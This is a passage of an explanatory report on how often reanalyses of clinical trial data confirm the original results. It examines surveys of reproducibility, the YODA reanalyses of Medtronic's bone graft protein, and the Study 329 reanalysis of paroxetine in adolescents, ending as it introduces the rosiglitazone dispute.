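A survey can avoid that problem by choosing a set of trials, asking for the data and reporting every result. Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, did this for 37 trials that The BMJ and PLOS Medicine had published under their data-sharing rules. They got usable data for 17. One researcher repeated each trial's main analysis exactly as the published article described it, and a statistician helped examine any discrepancy.

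Fourteen of the 17 matched fully. For one more, the article was too vague about how its authors had adjusted their results, and they didn't answer a request to explain. The other two trials had discrepancies but kept their conclusions:

- **Therapy after a suicide attempt.** The original analysts had treated repeated attempts by the same person as if they came from different people. Correcting this hardly changed the estimated benefit.
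- **Electrical brain stimulation for back pain.** Several estimates differed, and one p-value fell from 0.58 to 0.13. Neither value is close to statistical significance, so the trial still found no benefit.

These results apply mainly to academic research. Twenty-six of the 37 trials had no industry support, and a company fully funded only one. The reanalysts also had to ask the investigators for further information on six of the 17 trials, and a sceptic cannot count on as much help from a company.

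Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, were much less successful in obtaining data. They requested data from 130 trials in ten leading surgical journals, half published before medical editors began to require data-sharing statements in July 2018 and half after. They received data for four trials, two from each period. Five of the later articles had promised data on request, but the team's requests to all five went unanswered.

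Bergeat and colleagues reproduced the results of all four trials. One trial had outcome data for only 88 of its 203 patients, and the original analysis included only those 88. They repeated that analysis and got the same result, so they counted the trial as fully reproduced. That is correct by their definition, but a doctor should still be wary of a result that leaves out more than half the patients.

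### The trials behind European drug approvals

Siebert and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on companies. They listed 292 main studies behind drugs that the EU approved from 2017 to 2019 and randomly selected 62, all sponsored by industry. They received data for ten (16%), after a median wait of 253 days. Investigators in the BMJ and PLOS Medicine survey typically sent theirs within four days. Of the 52 trials whose data Siebert and colleagues did not receive, 40 were sponsored by companies with a data-sharing policy.

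The conclusions of all ten reanalysed trials held up, across 23 main outcomes and comparisons. Siebert and colleagues report that only 16% of the 62 trials were reproducible, because they counted every trial without data as a failure. A reader who sees only that figure could easily think that most of the trials had failed reanalysis, when most could not be reanalysed.

Some of the ten successes also took a second attempt. The reanalyst first worked from the protocol, without the company's statistical analysis plan. If his conclusion differed from the company's, he received the plan, corrected any departures from it and tried again. Siebert and colleagues classified five of the ten trials as matching only after this second step. For half the trials, a trained outsider with the protocol and the data apparently didn't reach the company's conclusion until he had seen its analysis plan.

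In two diabetes trials, three estimates of the drug's effect on blood sugar never matched the originals exactly, differing by 0.13 to 0.23 standard deviations. The differences didn't matter because the effects were so large, and the company said that anonymising the data had made an exact match impossible. Anonymisation had also removed the patients' body weights, so nobody could check whether the drug reduced weight, an important secondary outcome.

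A result can reproduce even when the article describes it misleadingly. One of the ten trials tested two doses of esketamine, a nasal spray for depression. The higher dose failed, so the protocol ruled out any formal test of the lower one. The article still reported the lower dose's p-value of 0.027 and presented the trial as supportive evidence for the drug. Siebert and colleagues classed this as spin, although the calculations were correct.

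There are reasons to expect few arithmetical errors in trials like these. Burgwinkel and colleagues note that the FDA routinely repeats companies' analyses before it approves a drug, so a company that plans to sell in the US knows the agency will check its numbers. Three of the ten trials also had no comparison group, which made their analyses simpler and errors less likely.

### Trials obtained through the platforms

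Gay, Baldridge and Huffman (2017), in *Feasibility, Process, and Outcomes of Cardiovascular Clinical Trial Data Sharing*, used YODA to repeat the analysis of SMART-AF, a trial of a catheter for treating an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. Although they had the datasets, a data dictionary, the case report form and the analysis plan, the work took 11 months, according to a summary by Global Health Trials. The main effectiveness and safety results were similar to the published ones, but some secondary analyses differed, and the team couldn't replicate some important findings. Burgwinkel and colleagues call this a successful reproduction. That's fair for the main results, but anyone relying on a secondary finding from SMART-AF would need to check whether it was replicated.

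A much larger test of platform trials stopped partway. In *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research*, Naudet describes a companion project to Siebert's survey that set out to reanalyse a random sample of 62 late-stage trials from the platforms. The team had reanalysed 21 when it withdrew its requests in early 2024: all six from YODA, 15 of 33 from Vivli and none of 22 from CSDR. Naudet blames slow peer review of the plan and delays in signing contracts, particularly during the pandemic, and was looking for funding to finish the project.

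Reanalysis reproduced the results of 18 of those 21 trials (86%). A second statistician still has to check the other three, and Naudet expects some of them to pass. The failures may well be due to the reanalyst's mistakes, like some of the mismatches in the rectal cancer exercise. If all three failures stand, the failure rate is 14% (95% confidence interval 3% to 36%). This unfinished project deserves more attention than it has had because it is the only one of these surveys to sample the platforms' own trials.

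### Why both findings can be true

The surveys mostly tested whether the same method gives the same answer on the same data. It usually does, because computers do arithmetic reliably. Most of the reanalysts in the 2014 review had instead changed the method or the outcome, which can alter some trials' conclusions. In the invented sleeping drug trial, anyone who repeated the company's analysis would get the same result, but that result would fail a reasonable robustness check.

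The surveys also started from data that had already been processed. Naudet and colleagues mostly received cleaned, coded datasets, and they point out that this left little room for a different conclusion. They contrast their results with Study 329, whose reanalysts went back to the case report forms and contradicted the published article. Study 329 also differed in that people already knew the article had misreported the trial. Someone who reanalyses a single trial usually has a reason to suspect it, whereas a survey covers every trial in its sample.

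Publication then filters the results. Suppose researchers carry out 100 reanalyses, and ten of them change the conclusion. If journals publish all ten but only 18 of the 90 confirmations, 36% of the published reanalyses will have changed the conclusion. That is close to Ebrahim's one in three, even though the true rate is one in ten. Nobody knows the real publication rates, so this example shows only that selective publication could account for the gap.

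The surveys have the opposite problem, because sponsors decide which trials can be reanalysed. Naudet and colleagues suspect that researchers who trust their own results are readier to share data. If ten of the 52 trials whose data Siebert's team couldn't get would have failed reanalysis, the true failure rate across all 62 trials would be 16%, but the team would still have counted ten successes out of ten.

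It isn't clear how strong this second filter is. The most common reason for withholding data in Siebert's survey was that patients were still being followed, which has no obvious connection with errors. Some people also share data that don't support their articles. Researchers who pool trials often check each dataset against its publication first. *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction* received data from the investigators of eight trials and rejected three because of discrepancies with the published papers. In one of the three, more than half the patients' records were duplicates. *Endometrial scratching in women undergoing IVF/ICSI* rejected two of 15 trials for similar reasons.

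That makes five rejections among 23 trials, a far worse record than in any of the surveys. The data came from the investigators rather than through a company platform, so the figure is weak evidence about drug companies. But it suggests that willingness to share data doesn't guarantee reliable results.

### How much ten successes can rule out

Ten successes out of ten don't mean that the failure rate is zero. If 10% of trials would fail, a random sample of ten would still contain no failures 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). The usual way to express the remaining doubt is to find the failure rate at which a clean sweep would happen only 5% of the time. For *n* trials with no failures, that rate is

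1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With ten trials, Siebert's result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

| Survey | Trials sought | Trials reanalysed | Changed conclusions | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergeat and colleagues | 130 | 4 | 0 | 53% |
| Siebert and colleagues | 62 | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Naudet and colleagues | 37 | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| All three | 229 | 30 | 0 | 10% |

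The third row leaves out the trial with the vague article. The last row includes both academic and company trials, so 26% is the better figure for a company's drug trial.

The 26% upper bound is slightly too low because the formula treats the ten trials as unrelated. Johnson & Johnson's drug business supplied three, all of esketamine, and Novo Nordisk supplied another three. If a company that makes mistakes tends to repeat them, the sample is closer to six companies than to ten trials, and the upper bound for six is 39%. Getting the upper bound below 5% would take 59 trials without a failure.

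Calculations of this kind don't cover the trials that sponsors withheld. The data in Siebert's sample can't rule out that all 52 withheld trials would have failed reanalysis. That is extremely unlikely, but the evidence against it comes from outside the survey, such as from the FDA's checks.

### Have YODA's reanalyses supported the original trials?

In his April 2024 talk, Ross, who co-directs YODA, listed as one of its achievements that replication studies had "supported – not undermined" the original trials.

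The published record mostly supports his claim, but it covers only four trials, SMART-AF and the three esketamine trials that Siebert's team obtained through YODA. The main conclusions of all four held up, but Gay and colleagues couldn't replicate some of SMART-AF's other findings, and one of the esketamine articles contained spin. Naudet's unfinished project also covered six YODA trials, but he doesn't say whether they include any of the three unresolved results. "Supported" fairly describes the published results, but with no failures in four trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 53%, which is too high to predict the next result with confidence.

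Siebert and colleagues name three published reanalyses of platform data, and only the one of SMART-AF agreed with the original. The other two were of Study 329 and of TORCH, a trial of inhaled drugs for chronic lung disease. The TORCH reanalysis suggested that the original article had overestimated the treatment's effect. YODA's record is better than that of the platforms as a group, perhaps because its trials were better or just because few people have checked them. Its record also depends on whether one counts its first project, a pair of reanalyses of Medtronic's bone graft protein.

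## Medtronic's bone graft protein: two commissioned reanalyses of the same data

For its first project, YODA arranged the reanalyses itself instead of waiting for researchers to apply. Medtronic paid Yale to hire two teams, one in Oregon and one in York, England, which separately reanalysed the company's spinal surgery trials of a bone-growing protein called rhBMP-2. Both teams found that patients did about as well with the protein as with the older treatment, and that the company-funded articles had left out many of the side effects in the trial records.

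### How surgeons and senators came to doubt the articles

Spinal fusion joins vertebrae so that they no longer move against each other, usually to relieve pain from a worn disc. Surgeons traditionally pack the gap between the vertebrae with bone cut from the patient's hip, and the hip can stay painful for a long time afterward. Medtronic's product, Infuse, instead uses a genetically engineered human protein that makes new bone grow. The surgeon soaks a collagen sponge in the protein and places it between the vertebrae.

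In 2002 the FDA approved Infuse for one operation on the lower back, done through the abdomen. Surgeons soon used it in other operations too, as the law allows. *A Review and Analysis of the YODA Trials* (Le and Kurd, 2014) cites an estimate that 85% of its use between 2003 and 2007 was outside the approved purpose.

Aspenberg (2011), in *Under-reported complications related to BMP use in spine surgery*, notes that 13 company-sponsored trials with 780 patients reported no complications from Medtronic's bone graft protein. But in 2008 the FDA warned surgeons about using it in the neck, after 38 reports of problems that included swelling severe enough to block the airway. In June 2011 The Spine Journal devoted an issue to the protein. The journal's editor, the Stanford surgeon Eugene Carragee, and his colleagues compared the published trial articles with FDA documents and other studies, and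 estimated that the risk of side effects was 10 to 50 times what the articles had reported.

The leaders of the US Senate Finance Committee opened an investigation the same month. According to the committee's *Baucus-Grassley Investigation Into Medtronic Reveals Manipulated Studies, Close Financial Ties With Researchers*, released in October 2012, Medtronic employees had edited and sometimes written parts of the articles, which did not disclose this. One employee had recommended against publishing a full list of side effects in a 2005 article. The company had paid the articles' physician authors about $210 million over 15 years.

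Medtronic denied improperly influencing the articles and said most of the money was for the surgeons' intellectual property. Federal prosecutors had closed their own investigation in May 2012 without finding wrongdoing, according to the Star Tribune's *Long-awaited Yale study raises questions about integrity of previous studies* (2013).

Medtronic's new chief executive, Omar Ishrak, first responded to The Spine Journal by defending the data the company had given the FDA, MedCity News reported. In August 2011 Medtronic signed a $2.5 million contract with Yale. By then it faced a class action as well as the government inquiries, according to MPR News' *Reviewers* (2013), so refusing to share the data would have been costly too.

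### Two teams with the same files

Yale held an open competition and chose Oregon Health & Science University and the University of York, which both specialise in reviewing medical evidence. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials of recombinant human bone* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) describes what happened next in detail, but it is not an independent account, because its authors include YODA's leaders and a member of each team.

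In December 2011 both teams received IPD from 17 published and unpublished trials with 2,091 patients, 1,077 of whom had received the protein. The teams also got the protocols, data dictionaries, internal reports, short case histories of side effects, and 1,229 reports of problems that the FDA had received after the product went on sale.

YODA gave both teams the same research aims, but each wrote its own protocol and neither knew the other's methods or results until publication. They sent questions about the data to a coordinator at Yale and never dealt with Medtronic directly. Company staff could explain how a trial was run or what a variable meant, but couldn't discuss the teams or their methods, as Medtronic's chief scientific officer, Richard Kuntz, described in *Yale-Medtronic Experience*.

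The company also kept the dates of patients' care in the files because the teams needed them to interpret the data. To protect privacy, it gave each patient a new random number and had an outside statistician certify that the risk of identifying anyone was minimal.

Medtronic had one chance to comment on the analysis, when the teams sent draft reports to YODA in August 2012 and the peer reviewers included a company representative. Le and Kurd are therefore wrong that Medtronic did nothing beyond supplying information about its product. But the teams controlled their own conclusions, and the published versions were unflattering to the company. The Annals of Internal Medicine published both reports in June 2013, 22 months after Medtronic signed the contract.

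### What the teams found

The York team combined all types of spinal operation. Mark Simmonds and colleagues reported in *Safety and effectiveness of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 for spinal fusion* (2013) that 11 of Medtronic's 17 trials were eligible, with 1,302 patients. They added 106 patients from a trial that Medtronic hadn't sponsored, after getting the data from the trial's investigators.

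In Oregon, Rongwei Fu and colleagues thought the operations too different to combine. They analysed each type separately, but found enough trials only for operations through the abdomen and one type of operation through the back. The table compares the protein with hip bone two years after surgery, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The health score runs from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | York, all operations | Oregon, through the abdomen | Oregon, through the back |
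|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bones fused | 12% higher (2% to 23% higher) | 5% higher (12% lower to 24% higher) | 16% higher (4% lower to 41% higher) |
| Physical health score | 1.9 points better (0.6 to 3.2 better) | 3.7 points better (0.9 to 6.5 better) | 1.1 points better (0.6 worse to 2.9 better) |

York concluded that the protein increased the chance of fusion, and Oregon concluded that it didn't. They disagreed mainly because Oregon split the patients into smaller groups, which made each estimate less certain. Averaging Oregon's two fusion figures, weighted by precision, gives an increase of about 10% (3% lower to 25% higher), close to York's 12%. Both approaches are defensible, because York found no sign that the effect varied between operations, while Oregon's separate figures are more useful to a surgeon who has already chosen an operation.

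Better fusion on a scan brought patients little benefit. York's team thought a change of about 5.4 points in the health score would matter to a patient, and every estimate in the table is smaller. York also found that the protein improved a 100-point disability score by 3.5 points, but a meaningful change would be somewhere between 4 and 17 points.

Oregon's disability result for operations through the abdomen is harder to dismiss. Low and colleagues list an improvement of 7.4 points on a 50-point scale (0.7 to 14.0), which might well matter to a patient. This fits poorly with Oregon's conclusion that the protein had "no proven clinical advantage", although the true effect could be close to zero.

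York found that pain at or soon after surgery was more common with the protein (odds ratio 1.78, 1.06 to 2.95). Oregon found more complications overall when the protein was used in the neck, including wound problems and difficulty swallowing.

The two teams' estimates of cancer risk over four years were almost the same. York found that patients given the protein had 1.98 times the risk (0.86 to 4.54) and Oregon found 1.82 times (0.84 to 3.95), and neither increase was statistically significant. Oregon also found a significant increase within two years, when patients given the protein were 3.45 times as likely to have developed cancer (1.98 to 6.00), but York gave no separate figure for that period. Few patients in either group developed cancer, and the cancers were of many different types, which makes a single cause less likely. The results justify warning patients about a possible risk but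 don't establish that the protein causes cancer.

The two teams' conclusions differed more than their numerical results. York advised surgeons to explain the trade-offs and let patients choose, while Oregon found it difficult to identify any clear reason to use the protein. Even the researchers who compared the two reviews in 2017 disagreed about how to interpret them. If Medtronic had commissioned only one team, readers could easily have taken that team's conclusion as the only reasonable reading of the data.

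### What the articles had left out

The York team also compared the trial records with the journal articles. *Reporting of industry funded study outcome data* (Rodgers, Brown and colleagues, 2013) found that articles and conference abstracts covered 11 of the 17 trials. The records of the published randomised trials listed 2,302 adverse events (medical problems after surgery, whatever their cause), and the publications reported 533 of them (23%). For trials of Infuse as approved, the publications reported 122 of 1,108 (11%). Some articles reported only "serious" or "related" events without defining either word.

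On benefits, however, Rodgers and colleagues got almost the same answer on pain from the pooled published results as from the patient records, and a similar one on fusion. Repeating only the main effectiveness analyses would probably have revealed little wrong, as in most of the surveys of reanalyses. Oregon was harsher about the articles. The university said in a statement quoted by the Star Tribune that company-sponsored publications had analysed or reported results in biased ways that made the product look more effective.

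The reanalyses neither confirmed nor refuted Carragee's claim that the risk was 10 to 50 times higher than reported. The records contained about four times as many adverse events as the publications, and about nine times as many for Infuse as approved. Orthopedics This Week, a trade publication that was openly hostile to Carragee, was therefore wrong to say that the reanalyses had refuted the claim and that the gap between the articles and the records was minimal. But these ratios don't confirm Carragee's figure, because they count problems in all patients, including those who received hip bone, while Carragee was estimating the risk from the protein.

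Nobody could calculate a reliable risk for several of the disputed harms. Le and Kurd note that the trials hadn't properly recorded unwanted bone growth, bone loss or retrograde ejaculation, which can make men infertile. Orthopedics This Week called retrograde ejaculation a "non-issue", but Oregon's team had said the data on it were sparse and raised concerns about a possible increase.

### How Medtronic and its critics responded

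Medtronic said in *First of Its Kind Independent Review of INFUSE Bone Graft* (2013) that the findings supported Infuse as safe and effective for its approved uses. It pointed out that its trials were designed to show that the product worked as well as hip bone, without the pain of removing that bone. This is a fair reply to the charge that the protein had no advantage. York's finding of more early pain doesn't refute it, since Low and colleagues locate that pain in the back and legs rather than the hip.

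Medtronic was less convincing on side effects. It said it had reported them fully to the FDA during the trials, but this doesn't explain why surgeons saw so few of them reported in journals. It also said the evidence didn't support a causal link with cancer.

Kevin Bozic, who chaired YODA's clinical advisory committee, didn't think anyone had been dishonest. He blamed small trials, poorly defined categories of side effects and a lack of communication between investigators. Small trials can explain why nobody noticed that a rare complication was more common with the protein, but not why articles omitted problems that trial staff had recorded. The employee's advice about the 2005 article suggests that some omissions were deliberate. Carragee called the affair a "debacle" and demanded better protection against conflicted research.

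Le and Kurd, both surgeons, doubted that the project had taught them anything, because their colleagues already considered the two treatments equally effective and avoided using the protein in the neck. That seems too dismissive, given how little of the side-effect data had been public.

Infuse stayed on the market, and the FDA approved more spinal uses in December 2015. A more recent review, *Translational Progress and Clinical Challenges in Bioengineered Bone and Joint Repair*, still finds no clear superiority over the patient's own bone.

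### The study Yale's teams never saw

The teams had data from all of Medtronic's completed spine trials of the protein, but not from a company study of patient records. Between 2006 and 2008, employees had collected the medical records of 3,647 Infuse patients at 26 sites, hoping to win approval for more uses. The company ended the project without reporting the complications to the FDA, according to the Star Tribune's *Medtronic's lost Infuse study, a question of risk* (2016). Medtronic said somebody had misfiled the data, and its staff found them in February 2013.

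Kuntz then told Krumholz, YODA's founder. The teams had nearly finished, and Krumholz decided not to give them the data because they were working on conventional clinical trials.

The Star Tribune's *Lost Medtronic data showed serious risks with Infuse surgical implant* (2018) later reported that the files contained 1,923 complications from 1,039 operations. Of these operations, 118 were on the neck, and 39 of those patients developed severe difficulty swallowing. Medtronic replied that the records showed no new types of problem.

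The records had no comparison group, so no one could tell from them how many of the complications the protein had caused. Medtronic argued in a statement printed by the Star Tribune (2016) that the records were outside the scope of Yale's review, whose meta-analyses used side-effect data only from clinical trials. But YODA had also given the teams the FDA's reports of problems after the product went on sale. If Medtronic had filed a report for each of the 1,039 operations in 2008, the teams could have had nearly twice as many of these reports.

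Medtronic told two senators that its spine department had no master list of its clinical activities, according to Ortho Spine News' *Medtronic says failure to report Infuse data was unintentional* (2016). Yale's contract covered all the company's data on the protein, but Yale could not have known about a study that the company had lost.

### What happened when anyone could ask

After the two reviews were published, YODA invited other researchers to request the same trial data. It received four requests, all within about seven months, and approved every one. Ross and colleagues report that two teams abandoned their projects because of other commitments and lack of time. Requests stopped after January 2014, and Medtronic withdrew the data the next year.

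Both completed projects were secondary analyses. One examined whether patients' characteristics affected the protein's benefits and harms. It began as a master's thesis at the Oregon team's university, Laurie's *Meta-analysis of the Influence of Patient Characteristics on the Effectiveness and Harms* (2014). The other examined how much it matters to patients when a scan shows that the bones haven't fused. By 2018 other researchers had cited these two articles eight times in total, compared with 532 times for the two commissioned reviews, though the reviews had been out three years longer.

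YODA sent these researchers the files directly instead of making them work in a secure research environment, so access rules don't explain the low demand. Recoding the files was a bigger obstacle, because Medtronic hadn't used the same format for every trial. The commissioned teams had also already answered the most obvious questions, so the open phase is an imperfect test of whether anyone would have checked the trials without being paid.

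### What the commission bought

The contract paid people to do the work and required them to cover every trial the company had supplied, including unpublished ones, and to finish on a schedule. The teams had draft reports ready about eight months after receiving the data. The researchers whom Siebert and colleagues describe typically waited that long just to get data from a single trial. An outsider requesting the data would have had little reason to reanalyse all 17 trials, and nobody would have arranged for a second team to do so independently.

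The $2.5 million, which covered both analyses and Yale's costs, works out at about $147,000 per trial. Le and Kurd doubted that anyone could do this for many products. For Medtronic, though, the total was little more than one day's sales of Infuse, based on an analyst's estimate of $750 million in sales for 2011.

Medtronic agreed to the reviews only after a medical journal, the Senate and the Justice Department had begun asking questions. When the results appeared, Infuse had been on sale for 11 years and surgeons had used it in at least half a million patients.

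## Two reanalyses of GSK trials: paroxetine in adolescents and rosiglitazone

Medtronic paid for the checks on its bone graft protein, but outside researchers requested the data on two GSK drugs themselves, through a site GSK opened in 2013. One team concluded that the antidepressant paroxetine had been neither effective nor safe for depressed adolescents, contradicting a 2001 article. The other team found more heart attacks in the patient records for the diabetes drug rosiglitazone than in GSK's summaries, but couldn't determine whether the drug causes them. Regulators had already acted on both drugs before these results came out.

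### What the 2001 article claimed

Study 329 began in 1994 at psychiatric centres in the US and Canada. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, gave eight weeks of paroxetine (sold as Paxil), the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo to 275 people aged 12 to 18 with major depression. The trial excluded adolescents who had a definite suicide plan or had attempted suicide during their current depression.

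Martin Keller of Brown University and 21 co-authors published the results in the Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry, concluding that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a critical account of company ghostwriting, a writer at a medical communications firm produced every draft, with limited input from the named authors. The authors have denied that anyone ghostwrote the article. The company sent it to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, a use for which the drug never had approval.

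The protocol named two primary outcomes and six secondary ones, and paroxetine did not do significantly better than the placebo on any that the reanalysts could test. The significant results came from four outcomes that weren't in the protocol. The company's study report says these were part of an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned who had taken which drug. If so, the company didn't pick them because of the results. But Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, report that they repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this plan and never received any.

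Keller and colleagues reported serious adverse events in 11 patients on paroxetine and two on placebo, but said the treating doctors had blamed paroxetine for only one of the 11. Such judgements can be odd. One doctor in the trial, knowing that a suicidal patient was on placebo, recorded the event as "definitely related to treatment" because the placebo hadn't worked.

### Reading 77,000 pages through a "periscope"

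In 2013 a group of researchers that included Peter Doshi, now an editor at The BMJ, started the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT) initiative. They asked sponsors to publish missing trials and correct misreported ones, and encouraged outsiders to do so if the sponsors wouldn't. GSK gave no sign that it would correct Study 329. It wrote that the 2001 article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and denied that it was false, fraudulent or misleading.

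Seven researchers, including Joanna Le Noury, David Healy and Jon Jureidini, reanalyzed the trial without funding. They sent GSK their analysis plan on 28 October 2013 and got approval on 4 December. They already had the study report and most of its appendices, which GSK had published on its website. They then gained access to the trial's datasets on a remote desktop and, after a long correspondence, to the case report forms of all 275 patients.

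They wanted the forms because the study report's list of side effects was incomplete. Some complaints had no code, and some events described in the patient narratives weren't on the list.

The forms filled about 77,000 pages, and the remote desktop, which the team called the "periscope", showed one page at a time. The researchers couldn't print pages, write notes on them, sort them or hand copies to several independent coders. One person read the forms, and a second helped with unclear cases. They spent about a thousand hours on 93 patients, or 11 hours each. At that rate, reading all the forms would have taken about 3,000 hours.

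The team read the forms of the 85 patients recorded as having withdrawn from the trial and of eight others whom the study report showed to have become suicidal. This was a sensible way to look for serious harm, but it left most of the patients who finished treatment unchecked, so nobody knows how many side effects are missing from the study report overall. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms the team read.

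### Efficacy on the planned outcomes

Le Noury and colleagues followed the company's protocol wherever they could. They used the last available score for patients who left the trial early, as the protocol required. The depression scale runs from 0 to 52, and a patient counted as a responder if their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below.

| Result at week eight | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | P-value |
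|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score (95% confidence interval) | 10.7 (9.1 to 12.3) | 9.0 (7.4 to 10.5) | 9.1 (7.5 to 10.7) | 0.20 |
| Responders | 60 of 90 (67%) | 55 of 94 (59%) | 48 of 87 (55%) | 0.27 |

The company had designed the trial to detect a difference of 4 points, which it considered large enough to matter to patients. Scores improved by 1.6 points more on paroxetine than on placebo. Based on the published standard errors, the confidence interval for that difference is roughly −0.7 to 3.9, so the trial came close to ruling out a 4-point benefit.

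Paroxetine looks better when only patients who completed the eight weeks are counted. Of those on paroxetine, 81% responded, compared with 65% of those on the placebo, and a simple test of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.05. But the protocol gave priority to the analysis that included patients who left early, for which the same test gives 0.12. The protocol also allowed two-group comparisons only if an overall test of all three groups was significant. It wasn't, but Keller and colleagues made such comparisons anyway.

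None of this required access to GSK's secure site. Le Noury and colleagues' efficacy figures matched the study report, and they wrote that the report alone would have been enough for the efficacy analysis. The company's statisticians had calculated the results correctly, but the article was misleading because it emphasized outcomes that weren't in the protocol. Anyone could have found this by comparing the article with the public study report.

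Later evidence also gives little support for using paroxetine in adolescents. *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents* cites a pooled analysis of trials with 5,260 young patients, in which paroxetine was better than placebo by 0.16 standard deviations, with an uncertainty interval from 0.86 better to 0.54 worse. Fluoxetine (Prozac) was better than placebo by 0.51, and its interval excluded zero.

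### Recounting suicidal and self-harming events

The table shows how many patients in each group had suicidal or self-harming events, according to each source.

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

One of the imipramine cases and one of the placebo cases in the reanalysis are only "possible".

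The first reason for the differences is that the company had coded most of these events as "emotional lability", a term from its own dictionary that could also cover ordinary mood swings. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' original descriptions with MedDRA, which regulators and GSK now use and which has terms such as "suicidal ideation". They coded the events before adding the names of the drugs.

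The second reason is that the reanalysts counted events over a longer period. Patients were supposed to reduce their dose gradually at the end of the eight weeks, and the company had assigned events from this tapering period to a later, six-month phase of the trial. It did this even for 65 patients who stopped at week eight and never took a dose in the later phase. The reanalysts included these events in the eight-week trial, along with events up to 30 days after stopping for patients who left because of side effects. One patient attempted suicide three days after stopping the drug, and the company had classed this patient as a dropout from the later phase.

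The longer period applied to all three groups, so it didn't make the comparison unfair. But the count may include events caused by withdrawal rather than by taking the drug. During dose reduction, 19 paroxetine patients had a total of 15 psychiatric side effects, compared with one among nine placebo patients.

Le Noury and colleagues didn't test these differences statistically because they knew of no valid way to interpret such tests for harms. But a test helps to show how much the recount matters. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.21 for the article's 5 against 1 and 0.02 for the reanalysis's 11 against 2. The reanalysts also list three patients whose classification others might dispute. If all three had taken paroxetine and were excluded, the count would be 8 against 2 and the p-value 0.10. Paroxetine has the most cases in every version, but the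 strength of the evidence depends on judgements about a few teenagers.

Keller and colleagues also made other psychiatric side effects hard to see by putting them in a "nervous system" category with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group. The category had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Without the headaches and dizziness, 61 and 15 remain, so the ratio rises from less than two to about four. The article also left out side effects that affected fewer than 5% of patients. It reported 265 side effects on paroxetine in total, while the reanalysts counted 481.

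The case report forms contributed less than one might expect. They revealed 50 side effects that the study report had missed: 23 on paroxetine, 17 on imipramine and 10 on the placebo. They also helped the team correct patients' recorded reasons for leaving the trial. Among paroxetine patients who left during the eight weeks or while reducing their dose, the study report listed suicidality as the reason for none, while the reanalysts listed it for five. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting* says the forms enabled the team to reclassify suicidal events, but Le Noury and colleagues' table gives the study report as the source for all 11 paroxetine cases. The thousand hours spent on the forms therefore added little to the best-known result, though the team could not have known this without reading them.

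Readers have some reason to be wary of the reanalysts. Healy had testified as an expert for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jureidini to analyse documents for a class action over Study 329. The team admitted that some of its members had come together because they doubted the 2001 article. Its best defence is that it published its coding, detailed tables and programs, so critics can change any decision they disagree with and redo the count.

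The recount also can't show whether antidepressants increase deaths by suicide, which are much rarer than suicidal thoughts and attempts. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, Dawson and Pies (2026) conclude that the evidence points to no increase in deaths by suicide among younger people. That conclusion is compatible with an excess of suicidal events in a trial of 275 people.

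### What the journal has done

The journal put no notice on the 2001 article for ten years after the reanalysis. It published an expression of concern on 30 September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Three weeks earlier, the lawyer George Murgatroyd had sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. He had represented families of children who died by suicide after taking Paxil. Murgatroyd and Jureidini think the lawsuit prompted the notice. The journal wouldn't explain the timing.

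The notice alerts readers to "concerns that have been raised" without naming them. Doshi called it "devoid of detail" and asked who was carrying out the review and whether the findings would become public. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times, some approvingly. Keller didn't respond to Retraction Watch's questions.

A judge dismissed the lawsuit on 24 March 2026, as Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports. Murgatroyd had sued under a consumer protection law but hadn't shown that a journal article is a consumer product. The ruling didn't address whether the article is accurate, and he may file again with a different argument. The journal's review was still under way, and Retraction Watch had reported no outcome by late June 2026.

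Murgatroyd also complained to the US National Library of Medicine, which runs the main index of medical journals. His *NLM complaint* (2026) alleges that several of the journal's own reviewers raised concerns about efficacy and side effects before publication. It adds that some of the article's authors, including the trial's principal investigator, testified under oath that the trial had shown only a "signal" of efficacy. This is one side's account, but if it's accurate, the journal had warnings 14 years before any outsider saw the case report forms.

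Without waiting for the journal to act, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, cite the reporting problems that reanalyses have found in influential trials and examine how much trials with poor data affect their estimates.

### Rosiglitazone: a dispute based on summaries

Rosiglitazone, which GSK sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The FDA approved it in 1999, and annual sales reached about $3.3 billion in 2006. In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The odds ratio was 1.43, with an interval of 1.03 to 1.98, according to *Thiazolidinediones*. They worked mostly from GSK's summaries because outsiders couldn't get the patient records.

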